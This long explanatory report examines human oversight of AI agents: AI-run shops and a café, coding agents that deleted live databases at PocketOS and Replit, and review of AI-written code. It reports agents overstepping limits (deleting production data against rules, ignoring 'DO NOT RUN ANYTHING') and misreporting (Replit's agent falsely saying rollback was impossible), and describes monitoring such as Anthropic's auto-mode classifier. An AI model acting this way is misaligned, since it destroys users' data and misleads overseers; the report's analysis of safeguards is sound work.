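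Andon Labs said this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act. Luna proposed the firing, which needed prior approval. Unlike the clerk who approves refunds on trust, the people at Andon Labs kept most of the authority. They chose when to raise the question, hinted at an answer and supplied more facts when Luna first proposed something milder, which would have let the worker keep the job.

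However, the earlier warnings were relevant, and any manager who had missed them would have needed to be told. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", and that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. The case doesn't test that promise, because the people and the agent ended up agreeing.

Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models to see whether the outcome depended on the model. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a separate test, the company's much older GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

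Three runs per model are too few for fine comparisons. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time has a 51% chance of doing so in all three runs, and a model with GPT-4o's 20% rate has the same chance of never recommending it. The replays also test what a model recommends once somebody has raised the matter, whereas Luna failed to raise it unprompted.

Hiring the replacement went worse. Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview. The seven models, each run three times, also favoured hiring in all 21 replays, and frequent job changes counted as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models how the dismissed worker had behaved, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna couldn't reach any of the candidate's referees but still gave the candidate a paid trial shift. It then recommended hiring again, as did the models in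 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then made at least one successful reference check a condition of the job, and the candidate wasn't hired.

A second opinion from another model would therefore have helped little. A rule set by a person stopped the hire because it required a fact from outside.

Luna also had trouble enforcing its own instructions. Barmann describes how the worker asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the worker to "STOP" and not leave the shop unattended. Instructions also can't replace hard limits when the agent is the boss. Blocking the card would have prevented the purchase.

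The staff disagree about what it's like to work for Luna. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, called Luna "a damn near non-entity", and said he was more worried about the shop's failure to make money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes other workers who called the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

### Staff who could not take a payment

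Andon Market has no human cashiers. NBC News reports that customers pick up a corded phone and tell Luna what they want to buy, and Luna creates the transaction on an iPad with a card reader. The attendants greet people and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy something at the shop while Luna was offline, The Next Web reports. An employee was there but couldn't accept cash, a card, PayPal or Venmo, because nobody had authorised the staff to take payments. The visitors then exchanged emails with the shop for about two weeks. Payment links failed, instructions contradicted each other and some messages got no reply. The two mugs they bought eventually arrived broken.

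An employee was in the shop when Luna, the AI agent that usually made its decisions, failed. The employee had no decision right over a sale and so couldn't complete even a simple one, which made Luna a single point of failure for taking payment. The visitors then had to pursue the purchase through the same agent that had failed them.

A lone attendant can also be a single point of failure, as the worker who opened 68 minutes late showed. A shop that needs both an attendant and an agent can't sell when either is absent. Suppose the attendant is present for 90% of opening hours, the agent is working for 95%, and their absences are unrelated. The shop can then sell for 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of opening hours. Letting the attendant sell without the agent raises this to 90%. Improving the agent can't raise it further, because the shop still needs the attendant to unlock the door.

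Andon Labs could let the attendant make sales during outages without giving them full control of the till. It could write a rule that if Luna doesn't answer within ten minutes, the attendant may sell goods at the marked price, up to $100 per customer. The attendant would need a card reader that works without Luna, a price on every item and some practice. Luna would need a record of the sales afterwards, or its stock figures would be wrong. The limit would keep the risk of theft or error small, and the attendant already works alone with the shop's merchandise.

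Andon Labs is running an experiment, so it has a reason not to let staff take over whenever Luna has trouble: it would learn less about what Luna can do. An ordinary business doesn't have this reason, but it could still leave its staff unable to take over by accident. Staff don't need to take payments while the agent works, so the owner may not discover that they can't until the agent fails and a customer wants to pay by card.

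### What the baristas knew

The Stockholm café should cope better with an outage because of how it divides the work. According to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, baristas make the coffee and serve the orders, while Mona, the AI agent, oversees nearly everything else. Business Today (2026) reports that Mona chose the coffee supplier, set the menu prices and applied for food permits. If Mona went offline for an afternoon, the baristas could presumably keep making coffee as long as they had supplies.

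The café had trouble because Mona, the agent placing the orders, knew less about the kitchen than the people working in it. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame". These details come from Andon Labs' own post, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

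A shelf of unwanted goods provides oversight only after the money has been spent. A barista with the right to hold an order until Mona answered a question could have stopped the purchase of the eggs. PC Gamer reports that Mona also sometimes failed to order bread, and on those days the café sold no sandwiches. The right to hold orders doesn't help when no order is placed, so the baristas also needed the right to buy a few loaves themselves.

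Mona also often messaged the baristas outside working hours. The café still passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, Petersson told Fortune.

Willison objects that the experiment affects suppliers and officials who never volunteered to deal with an AI agent's mistakes, whereas the staff at least know that they work for one. He thinks a person should review what such an agent sends to outsiders. This would require prior approval only for messages that leave the business, so Mona could still set coffee prices without it.

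### The money, and the charge that it is all a stunt

None of the three businesses has been a clear commercial success. Claudius improved the most. By the end of the second phase, its loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, although the sums were small. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

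Andon Market had $100,000 in the bank at its launch and $61,186 five months later, according to 凤凰网's summary of the TIME report. The balance fell by about $7,800 a month. At that rate the rest would last about eight more months, while the shop's lease runs for three years. Some of the money presumably went on fittings and on goods that the shop can still sell, so the $38,814 fall in the balance is not all a loss. But The Next Web reports that the shop has yet to make a profit. The café began with just over $21,000. Within weeks of opening, it had taken about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports.

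There are reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from these experiments. Barmann calls Andon Market a stunt with no clear purpose except to market the company behind it, although he adds that it could foreshadow what happens at ordinary businesses. The shop's lead attendant told Axios that "we're not pushing sales". Andon Labs also has a position to promote. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, describes the safety that comes from humans in the loop as "a mirage". In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders respond that AI-run businesses are coming anyway and that they would rather run the first ones themselves while monitoring every interaction.

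The criticism applies most strongly to the dismissal. Headlines presented it as an AI boss's decision, but people started and finished the process, and the case involves one worker in one shop. The customers were also atypical. Some came to Andon Market because they had heard about the AI, and Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick Claudius. These experiments therefore can't show how often AI managers in general make mistakes.

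They are better evidence of how things can go wrong. Andon Labs itself disclosed the forgotten handbook and the reminder, though doing so weakened its headline. The outage that left two customers unable to buy a mug also reflects badly on an AI-run shop.

Stronger models have also replaced all of those that ran Claudius, and the developers of the models that Luna and Mona started on have since released better ones. A newer model might well remember its own handbook or recognise an illegal onion contract, but it would not help an attendant who isn't allowed to take a payment.

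Newer models may also make different mistakes. Claudius, Cash, Luna and Mona were nearly always too lenient, so the people around them mostly had to make them stricter. Petersson told Inc., in a story reprinted by The Star, that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". In his company's replays, the more capable models recommended dismissal more consistently. With a stricter manager, the reviewer at Andon Labs would instead have to look for reasons to keep a worker.

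## Coding agents that deleted live data

Andon Labs' AI managers wasted money on eggs and seat covers, but the shop and the café kept their records. A coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a company's computers, can do far more damage in far less time. In April 2026, one deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles.

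### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted a step-by-step account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, it was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them.

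The agent ran into a problem with a credential, the digital key that lets a program use a service. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the cloud company that hosts PocketOS. It used a credential with wider powers than the task needed. Railway's system carried out the command at once, and the deletion took nine seconds. It removed the live database and the backups stored with it.

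On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could get, which was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings made since then from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the last three months were still paying for PocketOS but no longer had accounts in it.

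The main facts are well supported because Crane and Railway agree on them, though each has reason to blame the other. Crane also showed his rules for the agent and the log of its session on camera in *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, produced by ServiceNow, which has a commercial interest because it sells software for controlling agents. Cursor and Anthropic had not commented publicly when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

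### What failed at each step

The agent made a bad choice when it could have stopped and asked Crane about the credential problem. Its instructions supported doing so. One of them, as the agent later quoted it, banned destructive commands in Git, the tool programmers use to track code changes, unless the user asked for them. That rule doesn't literally cover deleting a storage volume, but ServiceNow describes a broader ban in Crane's own rules file.

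It is less certain why the agent chose deletion. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the test system, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. A wrong guess about the test system is a plausible explanation, but an apology written on request is poor evidence that the agent made that guess.

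The bad choice led to a deletion because the credential carried the power to delete. Railway's computers had no record of who at PocketOS should be allowed to delete a database, so they checked the credential and allowed the deletion. Crane had created the credential for a routine job and says he had no idea it could be used to delete a database. Permission to delete is a decision right, and PocketOS had granted it without noticing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Crane kept formal authority over the database, but any program holding the credential had real authority.

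The two companies disagree about whose fault that was. Crane writes that every Railway credential had full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the setup steps didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

Railway also didn't ask anyone to confirm the deletion. When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data. When a program sent the same command through the API, the interface that software uses, Railway destroyed the data immediately. Railway's staff knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to remove one of two conflicting volumes deleted the wrong one and lost live data, according to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026),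 a post on Railway's support forum. The post doesn't mention AI. An employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard".

According to the legal blog American Legal Blogger (2026), PocketOS had not set up its agent to require a person's approval before destructive commands. Crane blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails against this kind of command in its documentation.

Finally, anyone who could delete the original data could also delete its backups. Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, included a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Such backups help if someone corrupts a table and wants yesterday's version, but they don't protect against a person or machine with permission to delete the volume.

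### Two days to do half an hour's work

PocketOS got its data back. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The "30 hours" in many reports is roughly how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his first post. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

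Railway could do this because it keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, in case a data centre burns down or its hardware fails. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which suggests they may also have survived. It is unclear from Railway's statements which copy it used.

Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. The two days before that are harder to explain, because Crane had written to Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and Crane's first post quotes a reply. By the following Wednesday that post had more than 6.8 million views. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April had also asked for any copy that Railway's infrastructure might hold, and the employee replied only that the deletion was permanent. That customer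 had a second support thread open and may have got more help there. Even so, a backup that only the supplier can restore is of little use to a customer who can't get the supplier's attention. Crane now wants cloud companies to publish how quickly they will restore lost data.

Railway then extended the 48-hour wait to deletions made through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. It also promised to make clearer what each credential can do. Customer complaints show that the delay is working. In August, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletion commands had no effect, even when repeated. Railway explained that the volume was waiting out its 48 hours and that it had emailed a link for restoring it. In another thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot told a customer that nobody, including staff, could shorten the wait. The delay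 is therefore a hard limit, though it causes some confusion and keeps unwanted storage for two more days.

### Limits that would have held

A narrow credential lets its holder do only one job. Developers can limit it to a place, such as one project or the test system, or to certain actions, such as reading data but not deleting it. In this case, limiting the credential to the actions its original job required would have stopped the deletion, but limiting it by place would not have protected the live database if that job involved the live system.

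Credentials can also expire, so a key that works for an hour is useless to anyone who finds it a month later. Abdelwahab describes the key the agent used as long-lived. Railway's newer connection for agents issues short-lived credentials, and the customer chooses which projects they cover. Expiry wouldn't help if the company gave the agent a new credential with full powers every day.

Test and live systems are separate only if a command given in one can't reach the other. At PocketOS, the agent was working in a test environment, but the credential it used also worked on the live system. The simplest fix is to put the live system in a separate account and keep every credential for that account off the machine where the agent works, so that an agent trying to delete something live gets an error message.

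Delayed deletion is designed on the assumption that somebody will eventually order a deletion by mistake. In an earlier engineering post, Abdelwahab describes how Railway's program calculates a deletion time, marks the volume as scheduled for deletion, and deletes it at that time unless someone intervenes. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, so with delayed deletion Crane could have clicked the link in the email and had his database back the same afternoon. But a 48-hour window that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closes for the weekend could miss it if nobody uses the deleted system until Monday.

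Backups that the agent's credentials can't reach are the last protection. A company might copy its database every night to an account with another supplier, using a credential that can add new copies but can't change or remove old ones. With such backups, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings. Even a copy on another continent is at risk if the same credential can delete it. A company can also depend on one supplier without noticing. Railway spread its systems across its own data centres, Google's cloud and Amazon's, but Latent Space's *Railway* (2026) notes that the company had a major outage on 19 May because the mechanism for locating customers' workloads still relied on Google.

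Crane's first demand is a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself. He would accept typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. An agent can also type a name, so a message to a person is safer. This is prior approval for a single kind of action. People who approve many agent actions tend to stop reading the requests, but a request to delete a live database should be rare enough to get some attention.

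| Protection | In place on 24 April? | Effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to the agent | Yes | None |
| Credential limited to the actions its job needed | No | Prevents it |
| Short-lived credential | No | Prevents it if the credential has expired |
| Live system closed to every credential the agent can use | No | Prevents it |
| Confirmation by a person, outside the agent's session | No | Prevents it if the person reads the request |
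| 48-hour delay | Only in the dashboard | Makes it quick to undo |
| Recent backup that the credential can't delete | Only Railway's own | Limits the loss |

The only protection that covered the agent's command on the day was the instruction, which the agent could ignore.

### Replit and the lost television series

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, the agent at Replit, an online service that builds software from requests in ordinary language, had also deleted live data against instructions. A user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, the freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. Bytebase, which sells database tools, argues that a freeze should be a hard limit, enforced where the database receives its commands. Automatic limits on trading work on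 the same principle.

The agent then overstated the damage. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin he couldn't roll the database back, and that he recovered the data by hand anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on a fallback that worked. After an agent damages data, a company shouldn't rely on that same agent to judge whether the data is recoverable.

The evidence for this case is also good, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly admitted the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. PocketOS lacked the first of these protections the following April.

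The third case is probably not an AI incident. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet quoted unnamed sources who said that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the claim that the production company let an agent into the server and the agent deleted hundreds of days' work beyond recovery. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. English-language outlets also covered the story. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reported that the premiere had moved from 22 November to 2027.

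TV4 denied it within days. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster's investigation found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the series again. TV4's investigation isn't independent, but a named executive's account of it is better evidence than anonymous sources. The series missed its premiere because the backup failed, and a working backup would have preserved the edit whether a person or an AI agent had deleted it by mistake.

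### An unreliable agent or bad permissions?

Most published commentary on PocketOS blames the permissions. ServiceNow argues that the model didn't fail but everything around it did. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reaches the same verdict in almost the same words about PocketOS and several other incidents. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) calls such deletions "tool failures". ServiceNow sells controls for agents, and Madden's post comes from a company that makes database tools, so both have a commercial reason to prefer this explanation. Railway had the opposite incentive, and Cooper's first statement to the press blamed a "rogue customer AI".

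ServiceNow's defence of the model is weak. It points out that the agent understood its rules and could explain afterwards which ones it had broken, but the person who wrote the rules most needs the agent to follow them. Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and watched the agent carry on.

Even so, permissions are the better place to start. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April made much the same mistake through the same interface, apparently without an AI agent. Delaying the deletions would have protected both companies. Abdelwahab writes that a human knows the difference between test and live systems. That is usually true, but people also pick the wrong item from a list.

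A more reliable agent is not enough, as a rough calculation shows. If an agent wrongly deletes live data once in 10,000 sessions, a company that runs 12,500 sessions a year (50 a day for 250 working days) has about a 71% chance of at least one such deletion. An agent ten times as reliable would cut this to 12%, so about twelve in a hundred such companies would still have live data deleted each year. With delayed deletion and a separate backup, the mistakes would be just as frequent, but companies could recover from most of them in about an hour. Cooper told Latent Space that an agent looking after live systems without safe tools will eventually delete the database.

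An agent's reliability matters more when it can't do its job without the permissions that let it cause damage. An agent that edits bookings, for example, must have permission to change them. If it gets one in fifty wrong for six weeks, no credential check will stop it, and the nightly backups will copy the errors. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and they may make fewer such mistakes.

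Nobody can tell from public records how often agents delete live data. Two collections of AI incidents include PocketOS, and both contain errors. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has a machine-written summary that reports "significant data loss" and misreports Crane's 30 hours of waiting as a 30-hour outage. The AI Incident Database reproduces a press report, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), that dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although April 25 was a Saturday.

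Even a complete list of deletions would not show how often agents delete live data, because it would not include the number of sessions in which they could have done so. Twenty deletions in 20,000 sessions would be alarming, but twenty in 20 million might compare well with human engineers. The rate for human engineers is just as hard to find. Crane's post drew millions of readers, while the customer who lost live data on 13 April got one reply on a support forum, and neither collection would include that case because no AI was involved.

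## Human review of AI-written code and research

Jer Crane wanted a person to confirm any command to delete a live database. Such commands are rare enough for someone to read each one. Ordinary code changes are far more common, and AI now writes them faster than people can check them. At many software companies, a programmer proposes a change to the shared code in a pull request, and a colleague must read and approve it before anyone merges it.

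He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to this arrangement at an unnamed mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not cap spending on AI tools. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

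Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Because developers started using AI tools at different times, He and colleagues could estimate how much of this increase came from AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rises 40% and those coworkers' output rises 10%, the estimated effect of AI is roughly 30 percentage points.

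On this measure, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at April 2026 levels of use. The developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The whole company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Human review became less frequent and less thorough.

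| Share of pull requests with | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Unreviewed pull requests grew faster than their share, because the total tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add.

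### What a steady share of reversals can miss

When a change causes trouble, programmers can revert it by submitting another change that undoes it. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period, and individual developers' shares didn't rise after they started using AI. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, because if weaker review had let through a lot of broken code, somebody would have had to undo it.

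But programmers revert a change only after someone has noticed a fault and traced it to that change. An unexploited security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does code that works now but will be hard to modify later. Programmers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer were 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

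The number of reverted changes can grow even when their share of all changes stays steady. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, and the people who deal with failures have to handle each one, however many good changes there were.

Reviewing also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works. If they read less of it, fewer of them will be able to repair it when an AI agent can't. Revert counts won't show this loss before such a repair is needed.

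### Much more code, few more releases

Human review may limit how much companies gain from AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes). But they published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

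Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing the launch. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and this later human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, where code and human effort both start at 1,

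output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

The power of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%, whereas doubling both inputs doubles it.

The estimates fit this explanation but don't show that review is the main obstacle. A release may contain more changes than it used to, and some of the extra code may come from experiments that nobody meant to publish. Low demand could matter too. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no rise in total use of new apps in any of them. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

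The company that doubled its output had a queue for careful review. Among merged pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Overall waiting times fell in early 2026 because more changes skipped careful review. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer advising companies to look at where people spend too much time and "see how AI can resolve that". If people spend too much time on review, a company that follows this advice will have AI approve some changes as well.

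### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before individual actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

As with the clerk who rejects few refunds, the 97% approval rate could reflect a good agent or an inattentive user. If 3 commands in 100 should be refused, a user who refuses exactly those approves 97%. A user who refuses 3 at random also approves 97% but stops only about 3% of the bad commands.

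The company can tell these two users apart by planting errors, like the wrong refunds in the clerk's queue, because the random refuser would miss nearly all of them. The planted errors have to resemble real ones and appear at unpredictable times, including late in the day. The company also has to make sure that a planted error never runs if a user approves it.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced the text of one permission request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

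The testers stopped only 6 dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, so human approval added almost nothing to the automated check. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

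Anthropic has a commercial reason to want its agent to work without interruption. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than an engineer working on her employer's live database. Still, even tripling the 13.6% catch rate would leave most of the dangerous commands approved. The result also applies more to approving single commands than to reviewing finished code, where the reader has more context and usually fewer decisions to make.

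Before Anthropic changed the default, many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

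Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures fit Anthropic's interpretation, but they are weak evidence that this kind of supervision works. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session, and the data can't show how many turns needed an interruption but didn't get one.

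### A week of review after output doubles

Suppose a team submits 100 code changes a week, and one in 20 has a serious fault. If a careful review takes 30 minutes and finds 60% of serious faults, reviewing every change would take 50 hours a week and miss two of the five faults.

AI now doubles the output to 200 changes, with the same fault rate. There are ten faults a week, and careful review of everything would take 100 hours. The table compares the team's options, using invented catch rates.

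| Arrangement | Hours of human review | Faults found | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before output doubled | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| Twice as many reviewers | 100 | 6 | 4 |
| 15 minutes per change, finding 35% of faults | 50 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Careful review of a random half | 50 | 3 | 7 |
| Careful review of the riskier half, which contains 8 of the 10 faults | 50 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| AI review of everything, plus careful human review of a random half | 50 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

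Doubling the number of reviewers keeps the share of faults found at 60%, but twice as many faults still reach customers. Even maintaining that share may take more than double the reviewers. If changes grow from 35 lines to 61, as the median did in He and colleagues' study, and review time grows in proportion, the team needs about 174 hours. New reviewers also take time to learn the code, and a surge of changes would overwhelm a team staffed for an average week.

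When reviewers spend less time on each change, every change still has a reviewer's name beside it, so this is the easiest option to adopt without anyone deciding to. Sampling makes it clearer which changes nobody has read. Reviewing the riskier half catches more faults than reviewing a random half, provided the team can tell which changes are risky. But a random sample lets the team estimate how many faults are in the rest, so it makes sense to reserve some of the 50 hours for randomly chosen changes.

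AI review does best in the table because of the generous assumption that the AI finds 60% of the faults and people then find 60% of the remaining faults in the half they read. If people miss the same faults as the AI, they add nothing, and four faults get through instead of 2.8. False alarms also take time. If the AI wrongly flags 20 good changes a week and a person spends half an hour on each, they use up ten of the 50 hours.

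He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Otherwise, busy reviewers decide which changes to skip.

### AI as the reviewer

By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company and was reviewing 84% of all pull requests, so AI now both writes and reviews much of the company's code. AI reviewers may overrate AI-written work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the group's standard for employees on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

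An AI reviewer with that preference could approve an agent's weak code and object to a colleague's better version. Epoch AI's tasks came from a single organisation and weren't ordinary code reviews, so the preference may be weaker elsewhere. A company can measure the preference in its own AI reviewer by giving it pairs of solutions whose quality engineers have already judged, without telling it who wrote each one.

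Scientific publishing has the same shortage of reviewers. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work, but AI now lets authors produce such writing with little effort. Kostakos therefore wants reviewers to ignore most of the writing, and expects that in the long run AI will both write and review papers.

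The evidence on AI reviewers of research is better than the evidence on Kostakos's forecast. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Of the points raised by AI reviewers but not by human reviewers, 81.8% were correct. But AI reviewers tended to repeat one another. The overlap between two AI reviewers, meaning the same criticism of the same part of a paper, was 20.9%, compared with 3.4% between two people and 5.1% between a person and an AI.

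An AI reviewer adds a good deal to a human one, but a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. Human reviewers overlap little in what they notice, which makes a second person useful but also means that each misses most of what the other notices. A panel of three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised but made only 46.3% of that panel's specific criticisms.

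People who have received AI reviews also have mixed opinions of them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed authors and reviewers after a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. But 49% thought the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

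### Who signs off at AI laboratories and software firms

Anthropic uses auto mode by default for all its own work with Claude Code, so the classifier rather than an engineer approves most individual actions. The company describes one long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand "pods" (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It doesn't say in the post who signs off on finished code inside the company.

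Some of its customers have moved human approval to the end of the job. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight that try to improve scores on its tests, and engineers receive the finished pull requests in the morning. Engineers make fewer and more meaningful decisions this way than if they approved each command. But if an agent makes a bad choice overnight, the engineer has to notice its effects in a large piece of finished work.

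Alphabet's finance chief told investors in early 2026 that agents write about half of the company's code, according to The Stack. The Stack also reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after a disruption to its service for tracking cloud costs. AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer. The Financial Times had reported that Amazon's AI coding tools caused at least two AWS outages. AWS published a rebuttal that GeekWire calls unusually pointed, and Amazon said the claim about a second outage was entirely false.

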